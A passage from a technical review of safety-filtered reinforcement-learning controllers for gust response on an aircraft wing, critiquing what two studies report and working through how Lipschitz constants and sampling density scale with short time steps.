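The combined controller kept the wing steadiest during the gusts, and it moved the flap far more gently than reinforcement learning alone. These figures measure performance rather than safety. A large swing means a plunge above 20% of the largest one without control, and crossing that threshold is not in itself a constraint violation. Kostelac and colleagues don't report how often any controller broke a constraint or how often the filter rejected an action. They also don't compare the combined controller with and without its filter, so the improvement may come entirely from the training. They give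 no computing times, although speed is the main reason for the design.

### What a valid constant would cost at high speed

At 1,000 steps a second, the second design gains little from using local constants. The state barely changes in a millisecond, so the factor $1 + TL_i$ is close to 1 whatever the constant, at 1.01 for $L_i = 10$ and 1.10 for $L_i = 100$. A global constant ten times larger than the local one would make the filter only about 9% more cautious about differences in the state. The designer could derive such a constant before the flight from the equations already available, which would avoid repeated evaluations in the air. If the filter has to allow for the 8-millisecond delay, the factors become 1.08 and 1.80, and the choice of constant matters more.

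Strong and colleagues' design has the opposite problem with short time steps. A boundary state has to move more than about $Lc$ inwards in each step, however short. If the time step is ten times shorter, the state moves only about a tenth as far, so the samples have to be about ten times closer together. For the wing's five state variables, that means 100,000 times as many samples. The designer could avoid this by holding each action for longer, but the wing would then respond more slowly to gusts.
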